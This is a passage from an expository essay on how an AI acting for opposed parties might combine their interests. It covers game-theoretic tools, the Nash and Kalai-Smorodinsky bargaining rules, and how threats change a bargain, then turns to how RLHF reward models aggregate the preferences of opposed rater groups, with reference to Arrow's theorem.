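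Designers could also treat the parties evenly by keeping expected utility but dropping Harsanyi's requirement that the AI be indifferent whenever the parties are. They could set the AI's utility for each outcome to that of whoever is worse off in it. For the chess players who value a draw at 0.5, the AI's utility would be 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a win by either side, so it would prefer a draw to a coin toss for the win. The players are indifferent between the two, so acting on this preference would not lower either player's expected utility.

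That is a single utility function, and it treats wholly opposed parties evenly. But it has no effect in the kidney case, where there is no middle outcome, and it can backfire if the parties are only partly opposed. If both players value a draw at 0.3, for example, the AI still chooses the draw, although both would rather toss the coin. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who think unanimous preferences should be respected when they concern sure outcomes but not when they concern lotteries, and those philosophers would have to accept results like this one.

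### Following each player's incentives

So far the AI has chosen the outcome. When the players choose their own moves, designers might want a function that tells each player whether a change of move would pay. A potential function does this. Whenever one player changes their own action and everyone else's stays the same,

change in the potential = change in that player's utility.

The prisoner's dilemma has a potential function. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The potential can therefore be 0 when both cooperate, 2 when only one does and 3 when both defect. An AI that maximized this function would choose mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

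Matching pennies has no potential function. Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1. Alice wants the coins to match, Bob wants them to differ, and both start with heads.

1. Bob switches to tails and gains 2.
2. Alice switches to tails and gains 2.
3. Bob switches back to heads and gains 2.
4. Alice switches back to heads and gains 2.

Both players are showing heads again, so a potential function would have to return to its starting value. But each of the four moves would have raised it by 2, for a total of 8. According to Hwang and Rey-Bellet, a two-player game has a potential function exactly when the gains around every four-move cycle of this kind add up to 0.

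Some zero-sum games pass the test. Suppose two archers shoot at separate targets and each cares only about the difference between their scores. Neither can affect the other's shooting, so the total of the two scores is a potential function. A coach who maximized it would give both archers good advice, even though neither cares about the total. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that a two-player zero-sum game has a potential only when each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on their own action and another that depends only on the opponent's.

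Most games lie between matching pennies and the archery contest. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proved that every finite game splits uniquely into three parts. The potential part contains the incentives that one function can track. The harmonic part contains incentives that run in cycles, as in matching pennies. The nonstrategic part contains gains and losses that depend only on other players' actions, so they can't affect a player's own choice.

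To find the parts of a game, one can draw a point for each combination of actions, join two points if a single player can move between them, and label each line with what that player would gain by moving. A mathematical tool for analysing flows then separates the gains that a potential function could produce from those that circulate.

Their formula for rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes shows how an AI can go wrong by following only the potential part. Suppose the winner gains 2 and the loser loses 2 when rock beats scissors, while the stake is 1 for the other two kinds of win. The potential part gives each player a bonus of 1/3 for choosing rock, nothing for paper and a penalty of 1/3 for scissors. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 4/3. An AI maximizing the potential would advise both players to choose rock, and either could then win by switching to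 paper. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing plan alone, each chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

Matching pennies is purely harmonic. In harmonic games, choosing every action with equal probability is always an equilibrium, and there is almost never an equilibrium without randomizing. But the split into potential and harmonic parts, like the one into shared and opposed parts, depends on the units of utility. *Decomposition of Games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2020) doubles one player's payoffs in matching pennies. If that player is Alice, the stake in the harmonic part rises to 1.5, and a potential part appears in which both players gain 0.5 if the coins match and lose 0.5 if they don't, even though Bob still wants them to differ.

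### One function, two directions

A single function can describe a zero-sum game completely if one player maximizes it and the other minimizes it. Take a penalty kick in football, where the kicker and the goalkeeper choose a side at the same moment. The function is the chance of a goal:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 60% | 90% |
| Kicker aims right | 90% | 30% |

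Here, "left" means the same side of the goal for both players. If the kicker always aims left, the keeper can dive left and hold the chance of a goal to 60%. If the kicker randomly aims left two-thirds of the time, the chance is 70% whichever way the keeper dives. The keeper can likewise hold the chance of a goal to 70% by diving left two-thirds of the time.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, guarantees that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If x is the first player's plan and y is the second's, and both may randomize,

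max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the least the second player can hold them to. The two are equal, and this number, here 70%, is the value of the game. An AI told to maximize the chance of a goal serves only the kicker, and reversing the sign of its objective makes it serve only the keeper.

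Game-playing programs that learn by playing against themselves use this symmetry. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go, used one neural network for both players. The network rated each position from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, from the point of view of the player about to move. A position worth 0.3 to White was worth −0.3 to Black, so the program reversed the sign when it changed sides. The players shared a network but had opposite objectives, like two AIs that act for opponents and each follow the rule "help whoever you act for".

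An AI can also advise both players with one objective, without reversing its sign for either. For any pair of plans, Hwang and Rey-Bellet add up what each player could gain by switching to their best reply to the other's plan. This total is zero in equilibrium and positive otherwise. If the kicker always aims left and the keeper always dives left, the kicker could raise the chance of a goal by 30 percentage points by aiming right. The keeper would gain nothing by switching, so the total is 30 points. An AI that minimized this total would advise both players to choose left two-thirds of the time.

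This is sound advice for each of them, but neither would want the AI to give it to the other. A kicker can score 90% of the time by aiming right against a keeper who always dives left. Once the AI corrects the keeper, the kicker can count on scoring only 70% of the time. The objective suits a teacher or a neutral analyst better than an agent hired to win.

### What a mediator can add

In partly opposed games, an AI can help a great deal by privately recommending a move to each player, even if both are free to ignore it. Candogan and colleagues include the standard example of two people choosing separately between two events, such as an opera and a football match. If both go to the opera, the first gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both go to the football match, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they go to different events, both get 0. When the players randomize separately in equilibrium,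 each expects only 1.2. If a mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same event to both, each expects 2.5, and neither can gain by going to the other event alone.

In a two-player zero-sum game, no such recommendation can raise either side's result above the value of the game. The keeper can hold the kicker to a 70% chance of scoring by diving left two-thirds of the time, and the kicker can guarantee a 70% chance by aiming left two-thirds of the time. Either player would do better to ignore advice that gave them a worse result than this. Both will follow the mediator only if the chance is exactly 70%, which they could have reached without help.

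Candogan and colleagues found an even stricter limit for two-player harmonic games in which both players have the same number of actions. In almost all of these games, both players would follow a mediator's recommendations only if the mediator picked each player's action independently, with every action equally likely. With three or more players, a mediator can sometimes arrange stable plans that the players couldn't produce by randomizing separately.

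A binding award can help when playing the game is costly. Hwang and Rey-Bellet analyse contests in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, as when two companies spend money to win the same contract. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side, and neither gets its spending back, even if it wins. In equilibrium each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, so each expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25.

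The companies are only partly opposed, because both would be better off if both spent less. But their incentives are those of a zero-sum game. Adding the other company's spending to each company's payoff, and subtracting a constant, makes the payoffs add up to zero without changing either company's best move. A mediator therefore can't get both companies to spend 10 just by recommending it. Following the advice would give each an expected payoff of 40, but either could raise its own to nearly 47 by spending about 22 while the other spent 10.

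If both companies agree to a binding award made before they spend anything, the AI can split the prize or toss a fair coin for it, and each company can expect 50. The entire gain is the 50 they would otherwise have spent. In matching pennies, players spend nothing to compete, so a binding coin toss gives them only what they could already expect from the game.

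## Choosing a compromise where interests partly overlap

When two parties are only partly opposed, there are often several agreements that both prefer to having none, and an AI acting for both needs a rule for choosing among them. Economists and mathematicians have proposed several rules, each with reasonable arguments for it. These rules often select different agreements, so the choice of rule partly determines who gets more.

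### Four rules applied to one dispute

Suppose companies A and B are negotiating a joint project and have three draft contracts. They can sign one of the drafts or agree to choose among them by lottery. If they do neither, both get the fallback.

| Outcome | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Contract X | 10 | 2 |
| Contract Y | 6 | 5 |
| Contract Z | 0 | 7 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The simplest objective is a weighted sum. With equal weights, X scores 12, Y scores 11 and Z scores 7, so the AI picks X, which is A's favourite contract but gives B little.

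Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, multiplied the parties' gains over the fallback instead of adding them:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where d_A and d_B are the fallback utilities. X now scores 20, Y scores 30 and Z scores 0. A lottery does slightly better than Y. An 11-in-12 chance of Y and a 1-in-12 chance of X gives A an expected utility of 6.33 and B 4.75, or (6.33, 4.75) for short, and the product is 30.08.

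Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. It first finds the most each party could get without pushing the other below the fallback, here 10 for A and 7 for B. It then gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In this example, an 86% chance of Y and a 14% chance of X gives A 6.55 and B 4.59, about 66% of the maximum for each.

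The fourth applies the worse-off rule from the kidney example to each party's gain over the fallback. Saglam calls this the egalitarian solution and traces it to the philosopher John Rawls. The result is a lottery with a 7-in-8 chance of Y and a 1-in-8 chance of Z, which gives each party 5.25 on average. It depends on a binding agreement, because if the lottery lands on Z, A gets no more than it would by walking away.

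Only the weighted sum is a utility function of the kind Harsanyi's theorem describes. Under the other three, the AI has to commit in advance to following a lottery's result, as with the coin toss for the kidney.

### The case for each rule

Nash derived his rule from four conditions, which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, summarize:

- Rescaling either party's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
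- No available agreement is better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they get the same.
- Removing options that the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice.

The contract dispute can illustrate the proof. If we measure A's utility in units of 6.33 and B's in units of 4.75, the lottery the rule picks becomes (1, 1). X becomes (1.58, 0.42) and Y becomes (0.95, 1.05), which each add up to 2, while Z adds up to less. No option can add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such an option with (1, 1) would raise the product, but (1, 1) already has the highest product possible.

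The real options all fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the two utilities still never add up to more than 2. In that set, (1, 1) is the only choice that meets the second and third conditions. The fourth condition means that (1, 1) remains the choice when only the real options are left, and the first means that the change of units did not affect the result.

The fourth condition is the most controversial. Nash defended it by suggesting that a proposed deal competes mainly with small modifications of itself, so remote alternatives don't matter. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates this condition. If contract Z becomes unavailable, the Nash rule still gives (6.33, 4.75), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves to (7.6, 3.8), because the most B could get has fallen from 7 to 5. An AI using the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs a reliable list of the possible deals, since a party can gain by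 adding an extreme option that it never expects to get.

Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up the fourth condition because the Nash rule can leave a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose parties A and B can choose among (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100), and both rules pick (75, 75). Then (100, 70) becomes available as well. For any positive utility A might get, B can now get more than before, but the Nash rule switches to (100, 70), so B's utility falls from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement condition forbids this, and their rule gives both parties about 77.

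Another argument for Nash's rule is that it predicts what hard bargaining would produce. Suppose the parties take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is a small chance that talks collapse for good. Kuhn and colleagues explain that rational bargainers' offers approach the Nash solution as that chance shrinks. An AI that applies the rule can therefore save both parties from having to bargain, but it also reproduces any advantage one of them would have had in bargaining.

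*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) places three of the rules on a single scale of aversion to inequality, with the sum at zero, the Nash product at one and the worse-off rule at infinity. Maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, so the Nash rule accepts a small change when one party's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. The sum rule compares the raw amounts instead.

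They also tested which rule people find more intuitive. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has a much larger product. When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the larger product.

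The participants were outsiders judging invented groups, so the result is better evidence of what a neutral public would accept than of what the parties themselves would accept. It also doesn't show that people want as much equality as possible. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants preferred the largest total to the best result for the worst-off. They also found important differences between people's choices and those of language models, including GPT-4. Designers who ask a model for a fair compromise may therefore get one that most people wouldn't choose.

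### Comparing one party's utilities with another's

B's utilities would describe the same preferences if every number were twice as large. Making that change, and then converting the results back to B's original units, shows which rules depend on the scale:

| Rule | Original result | After doubling B's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (10, 2) | (6, 5) |
| Nash | (6.33, 4.75) | (6.33, 4.75) |
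| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.55, 4.59) | (6.55, 4.59) |
| Worse-off party | (5.25, 5.25) | (7.6, 3.8) |

The change helps B under the sum, which now gives B's gains twice the weight, but hurts B under the worse-off rule, because B now appears to gain twice as much and to need less help.

Designers using either of these rules therefore need a common scale. They often set each party's fallback to 0 and its best possible result to 1 before adding. In the contract dispute, dividing A's utilities by 10 and B's by 7 gives X a score of 1.29, Y 1.31 and Z 1. The AI now picks Y, whatever units the parties started with. In effect, this scale gives equal importance to what each party would pay to move from the fallback to full control of the decision. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets a similar method this way.

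Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, defends this version of the sum. He imagines an arbitrator choosing one rule for all future disputes. The arbitrator prefers rules that are better for everyone, ranks random mixtures of rules consistently, and is indifferent between always giving the whole gain to A and always giving it to B. Pivato proves that this arbitrator would never rank another rule above the normalized sum.

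Using a scale from 0 to 1 for each party treats full control as equally important to both, which is questionable. Suppose one neighbour wants to play the drums until midnight and the other has an exam in the morning. If the drummer would lose only a little pleasure by stopping at ten, while the student could fail the exam, most people wouldn't consider full control equally important to both.

Other scales look just as even-handed. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that one could instead set each person's worst option at 0 and make their utilities add up to 1 across all the options. In the contract dispute, this gives X a score of 0.77 and Y 0.73, so the AI goes back to choosing X. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several methods and tentatively favours giving every utility function the same variance, a measure of how widely its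 values are spread. With equal variances, the AI chooses Y.

The same paper warns against choosing a new scale for every decision, because this can make an AI's choices form a cycle. Suppose three parties rank options P, Q and R as P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, and the AI chooses between two options at a time. The scale from 0 to 1 gives each party's favourite of the two one point and the other zero, so the AI follows the majority. It chooses P over Q, Q over R and R over P. The paper recommends setting the scale once, across all the decisions the AI might face.

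As *Fair Utilitarianism* notes, Sen and the economist John Weymark argued that utilities derived from choices between lotteries can't be treated as measures of well-being without a separate argument. Designers can look for other evidence of how much each party has at stake, such as pain or lost time and income, but deciding how to weigh it is a moral judgment.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid comparing the parties' utilities, so they can't take need into account. Suppose a large company and someone with only $10 to their name can divide $100 if they agree, and otherwise get nothing. The company's utility rises in proportion to the money it gets, and the person's rises with the logarithm of their wealth. The Nash rule gives the person about $34, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives them about $36. Both rules give the company more because the first few dollars are worth so much to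 the person that a small share provides most of their possible gain. Many people would want a compromise to favor the person instead.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats these two rules as normalizations too, because they in effect choose the weights for a sum. In the contract dispute, the Nash rule's weights are 1/6.33 for A and 1/4.75 for B. These weights come from the options and the fallback, so they don't measure whose interests matter more.

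### How the fallback decides the result

In the car sale, the Nash rule splits the $2,000 gain equally and sets the price at $13,000, if utility rises in proportion to money. If a second buyer offers the seller $13,000, the seller's fallback improves and only $1,000 of gain is left to share. The rule now sets the price at $13,500, so the first buyer pays $500 more even though the car's value to that buyer has not changed.

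In the contract dispute, changing the fallback affects some rules more than others. If B receives an outside offer worth 4 while A still gets 0 without a deal, the Nash outcome moves from (6.33, 4.75) to (4.5, 5.5), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome moves to (4.04, 5.65). The outcome under the worse-off rule changes most, to (2.25, 6.25), because that rule gives both parties equal gains over their fallbacks.

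The equal-weight sum doesn't depend on the fallback, so the AI would still propose X, and B would reject it. If the designers restrict the AI to agreements that both parties would accept, it picks a lottery worth 7.33 to A and 4 to B, which gives A the whole gain and B nothing beyond its outside offer.

### Choosing threats is a wholly opposed game

If the fallback affects the agreement, each party has a reason to change it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points of utility, and the fallback gives A a points and B b points. Under the Nash rule,

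A gets 50 + (a − b)/2, and B gets 50 − (a − b)/2.

The split depends only on the difference between a and b, so A can gain by worsening its own fallback, as long as it worsens B's by more. Suppose A threatens that if talks fail, it will start a price war in which A would lose 5 points and B would lose 20. The rule then gives A 57.5 points and B 42.5, and the price war never happens.

B can answer with its own threat, which would take 5 points from B and 20 from A if carried out. The agreement returns to 50–50, but each side would now lose 25 points if the talks broke down.

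In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cover threats like these. In the first stage of his model, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, each party commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. In the second, the parties bargain and reach the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Since that agreement is always Pareto-optimal, any change in the threats that gets A a better deal gets B a worse one. The first stage is therefore a wholly opposed game, even though both parties want an agreement in the second. In *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, Demski points out that the first stage is wholly opposed only because the parties expect to bargain afterwards. Without that bargaining, the threats could leave both worse off.

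Nash's model needs an umpire who forces each party to carry out its threat. Without one, he wrote, a threat would have "little meaning", because the party that made it usually wouldn't want to carry it out. If a party could delegate its threat to an AI that couldn't back down, the AI would play nearly the same role as Nash's umpire.

### Should an AI honour a fallback made by threats?

The main argument for using the real fallback, however it came about, is that parties can leave. In Fearon's territory dispute, a state with a 70% chance of winning a war would reject any share below 60, so an AI that insisted on an even split could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

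The argument against honouring threats is that it rewards people for making them. If A knows a credible threat of a price war is worth 7.5 points, it has reason to spend up to that amount preparing the threat. B has the same incentive, and their preparations can use up much of what the agreement was supposed to save.

Designers can reduce this problem by using two fallbacks. The AI measures each party's gains against what would happen if neither carried out a threat, and uses the real fallback only as a minimum for each party. In the price war example, it still proposes 50–50. A prefers 50 to the −5 it would get by carrying out its threat, so A gains nothing by making the threat.

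This approach still takes power into account when necessary. If the alternative to an agreement is war, the fallback in the territory dispute is 60 for the stronger state and 20 for the weaker one, and the Nash rule gives them 70 and 30. An AI that starts from an even split and uses the war outcome only as the minimum each state must receive gives them 60 and 40. The AI would be wise to offer the stronger state slightly more than 60, since a small error in estimating the odds could otherwise make war the better choice for that state.

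Someone has to decide what counts as a threat. A useful test is whether the party would want to take the action if it had no effect on the negotiation. A seller would want to take a better rival offer for the car anyway, so mentioning one is clearly not a threat, whereas promising to wreck the buyer's credit rating clearly is. A strike is harder to classify. Workers lose wages by striking and do so to pressure their employer, yet refusing to work on bad terms is also an ordinary way of turning down a deal. An AI that ignored the possibility of a strike would leave workers with little bargaining power, while their employer could still refuse to raise wages.

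The test also doesn't address inequality that nobody created as a threat. A tenant with nowhere else to go has a bad fallback even if the landlord has made no threats. Designers could instead measure gains from a decent minimum, such as the tenant having somewhere to live, but the landlord might then refuse to use the AI. The more an AI corrects for unequal power, the less reason the stronger party has to accept it voluntarily. A court or regulator that can require both sides to take part has more freedom to correct for unequal power.

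### Dividing a list of items

Nash illustrated his rule for choosing a compromise with a trade between Bill and Jack, who value nine items differently. Under this rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale of value, and Jack gains 5 on his.

Adjusted Winner, a procedure devised by the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor, puts both parties on the same scale by giving each of them 100 points to distribute among the items. Suppose two firms are ending a joint venture:

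| Item | Firm A's points | Firm B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 50 | 30 |
| Factory | 30 | 20 |
| Brand | 15 | 40 |
| Vans | 5 | 10 |

1. Each item goes to the firm that gave it more points. A gets the patents and the factory, worth 80 to A. B gets the brand and the vans, worth 50 to B.
2. A is ahead, so it must hand something over. For each of its items, divide A's points by B's. The patents come to 1.67 and the factory to 1.5.
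3. A starts with the item that has the lowest ratio, because that costs A the least for each point B gains. Handing over the whole factory would put B ahead, so the firms share it.
4. A keeps 40% of the factory and B gets 60%. A now has 50 + 12 = 62 points, and B has 50 + 12 = 62.

Splitting every item equally would have given each firm only 50 points. If the points are accurate and can be added together, no other division is better for both firms, and neither would prefer the other's share. The procedure needs to split at most one item. If that item can't be physically divided, the firms can share ownership or sell it and split the money.

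The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would choose this same division if both firms got nothing without a deal, since each could get at most 100 points. The Nash rule would let A keep about 92% of the factory because A values it more than B does, giving A about 77.5 points and B about 51.7.

The best-known weakness of Adjusted Winner is that a party can gain by lying if it knows the other's points. If A reported 35, 22, 38 and 5, it would keep five-sixths of the factory, which would raise its true score to 75 and lower B's to about 53.

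The procedure can also go wrong when both firms are honest. Adding the points only works if each item is worth the same whatever else a firm receives, but a factory may be of little use without the patents. Such firms should list the two as a single item. And because each firm has exactly 100 points, the points can't reflect that one will go bankrupt without the factory while the other merely finds it convenient.

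### Signs of a badly set objective

Before an AI makes any decisions, designers can catch some mistakes by multiplying one party's utilities by ten and running the objective again. If the result changes, the objective depends on how the parties' utilities are scaled against each other, and the designers should be able to explain why they chose that scale.

They can also make small changes to the weights. In the contract dispute, the AI switches from X to Y once B's weight exceeds 1.33 times A's. B gets 2 at a ratio of 1.32 and 5 at a ratio of 1.34. Few designers could estimate the right weights that precisely, so a result this close to the switching point is little better than a guess.

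Other signs appear once people use the system. If one party keeps rejecting the AI's proposals, the AI may be underestimating that party's fallback. If the parties start spending money to make a breakdown worse for each other, the objective is probably rewarding threats. If both sides change a settlement together soon after signing it, the AI probably overlooked an option or misjudged what they wanted.

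Some problems appear only over a series of decisions. If the units are comparable, choosing X over Y once might be defensible, since A gains 4 and B loses 3. But if the same two companies faced that choice ten times, an AI maximizing the equal-weight sum would pick X every time, leaving A with 100 and B with 20. Choosing Y each time would have given them 60 and 50.

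## Training one model on the preferences of opposed groups

In the cases discussed so far, the designers knew each party's utilities and chose a rule for combining them. Developers of language models usually collect many people's judgments of a model's answers and train the model on all of them together, without knowing those people's utilities or choosing such a rule. The training method therefore determines how the judgments combine. When those people belong to opposed groups, the result depends heavily on which group supplied more of the judgments.

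### From comparisons to a tuned model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps.

1. People called raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that a rater picks a is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that a wins 88% of the time. The developers look for the scores that best predict the raters' choices.
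3. Developers tune the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the ideal result of the third step. For two answers, it comes to

new odds of a = starting odds of a × e^((r(a) − r(b)) / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty lets a small gap in scores cause a large change in behavior.

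Now suppose a share p of the raters always picks a and the rest always pick b. The scores fit best when they predict that a wins a fraction p of the time, which makes the gap ln(p / (1 − p)). If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the tuned model gives the majority's answer this often:

| Raters preferring a | Gap in scores | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
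| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the model reproduces the split among the raters. A weaker penalty amplifies the majority's lead, much as the weighted sum in the car sale gave the seller a complete win when the weights were split 51–49. Here, each group's weight depends on how many of its members are recruited as raters. If two groups are equally common among users but one supplies 60% of the raters, the model favors that group's preferences.

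At 50–50 the gap is zero and tuning leaves the model unchanged, including any bias it had towards one group. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population can produce the same results as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. The reward model therefore can't distinguish the two. Asking each rater the same question twice would help, because indifferent raters would contradict themselves about half the time, while committed ones would almost always repeat their first choice.

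Many developers discard information about disagreement before they train a model. They show each pair of answers to several raters and record only the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split on every pair looks the same as unanimity.

A minority's preference can be ignored even when nobody opposes it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested movie-review preferences where the majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted concise text and didn't care about tone. Short, positive text would have pleased both groups, but the tuned model wrote positive text and ignored the wish for conciseness. This can happen when the majority's random choices on length dilute the minority's preference. If the minority is 10% of raters and each group chooses at random on the trait it doesn't care about, the concise answer wins only 55% of comparisons, which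 gives it a reward advantage of 0.2 in a Bradley-Terry model. The positive answer wins 95%, for an advantage of 2.9.

### Compromises and near-copies

With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, provided the reward model can give every answer any score. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that tends to favor answers with broad support.

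That tendency doesn't necessarily help two opposed groups. Suppose each group ranks its own answer first, a compromise second and the other group's answer last. If the groups are equal in size and raters always pick the answer they like better, every comparison splits 50–50 and all three answers get the same score. If the first group has 60% of the raters, its answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the compromise 50% and the other group's answer 40%. These scores would be the same even if both groups thought the compromise was nearly perfect.

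Raters' mistakes can reveal what their rankings hide. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a rater with utilities u(a) and u(b) picks a with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(a) − u(b))),

where β measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is about 4.6, a rater picks the worst possible answer over the best only 1% of the time, but makes many more mistakes when the answers are close in value.

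Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and each values its own answer at 1 and the other group's at 0. If both value a compromise at 0.7, it beats either side's favorite 58% of the time. If both value it at 0.5, it wins exactly half the time. As with the draw in chess, the compromise has an advantage only when its average value to the two groups is above 0.5, which is the average for either favorite.

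The scores also depend on which other answers raters see. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer a to answer b, and the rest prefer b. A developer adds a slightly worse copy of b, which everyone ranks just below the original. Answer a still wins 60% of its comparisons, but b now wins 40% against a and 100% against its copy, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks b first. This could easily happen by accident, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but developers have to decide what counts as close.

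### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The near-copy example breaks one of the conditions in a famous theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a finite group of people each rank at least three options, and we want a rule that turns their rankings into a single social ranking. Arrow's conditions are:

- The rule produces a complete and transitive social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
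- If everyone prefers X to Y, the social ranking puts X above Y.
- The social ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for any X over any Y always settles the social ranking of the two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions, so designers have to give something up, but he did not show that every rule is bad. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues say the usual lesson is to relax the third condition, which leaves many rules to choose from. These rules can give very different results. In one of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner.

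Arrow's theorem isn't the main obstacle when there are only two wholly opposed groups, because majority voting then adopts the larger group's ranking, which is already consistent. The problem Arrow identified arises only with more complex patterns of disagreement, such as the three-way cycle discussed in the comparison of utility scales.

Standard reward models do not meet the third condition, and they can violate the second too. In practice, a reward model calculates its scores from features that many answers share, so raising one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, with a simple reward model of this kind, the best-fitting scores can rank Y above X even when every rater prefers X.

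Reward models may also use more than rankings, which puts them partly outside the theorem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a by only 0.1 and 40% prefer b by 1. If everyone always picks their favorite, a wins 60% of the time. If they make mistakes as Gölz and colleagues assume, with a β of 4.6, a wins only 37%, because its supporters often pick b by accident. The reward model then scores b higher, which favors the smaller group, the one with more at stake.

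This requires an assumption about how to compare people's utilities. If β is the same for everyone, people who choose consistently must care more. But a careful rater with mild preferences can produce the same choices as a careless rater with strong ones. The assumption that everyone is equally careful is therefore doing the work of an exchange rate between their utilities. (The analysis also takes for granted that raters answer honestly.)

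### Should the objective itself be uncertain?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems, partly because an AI might be able to compare people's preferences. He is more worried by theorems from population ethics, which concerns how to compare futures with different numbers of people. These show that several principles most people find compelling can't all be true of one ranking. One such theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, produces a cycle:

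1. Some population in which everyone is very well off is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living, however large.
2. Making everyone in the first population slightly better off, and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
3. If enough people are added, an equal population of the same size is at least as good, even if everyone in it is only slightly better off than the added people were.
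4. Making everyone in that equal population a little better off is an improvement, though their lives may still be barely worth living.

Steps 2 to 4 lead to a population better than the first, which contradicts step 1. So an AI with a single, certain utility function must violate at least one of the four principles. Eckersley argues that such an AI shouldn't make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, and that its objective should be uncertain instead.

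One way to do this is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two comparisons in the cycle must be left open, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Another way is to assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of n steps, at least one is 1/n or more.

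Philosophers who accept one of the unwelcome conclusions can keep a utility function without uncertainty. Eckersley replies that adopting such a function would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which conclusion to accept. That seems reasonable for an AI making decisions about future populations, but it is less helpful in a dispute between opposed groups, because each group can have a consistent ranking and there may be no cycle to avoid.

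Uncertainty also has to change how the AI makes decisions. If it gives each group's utility function a 50% probability and maximizes the average, it is maximizing a weighted sum again. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as choosing randomly among the actions likely enough to be best, or asking for supervision unless one action is clearly ahead. With two completely opposed groups and equal probabilities, no action is ever ahead, so an AI following the supervision rule would keep asking the people who disagree to decide.

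### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already combine people's preferences, so they should choose the method deliberately, drawing on social choice theory. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted.

In one of their proposals, a panel ranks the answers to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before anyone fits a reward model. In another, developers train a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer. They then use it to simulate the ratings of a representative sample of the public and combine those ratings, which avoids favoring whichever group supplied more raters.

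An explicit rule can't create common ground between wholly opposed groups. A majority rule that treats all raters alike still sides with the larger group. But people can see the rule, object to it and check who was on the panel. In standard training, the same decision is hidden among technical details such as the strength of a penalty.

### How far can average welfare fall short?

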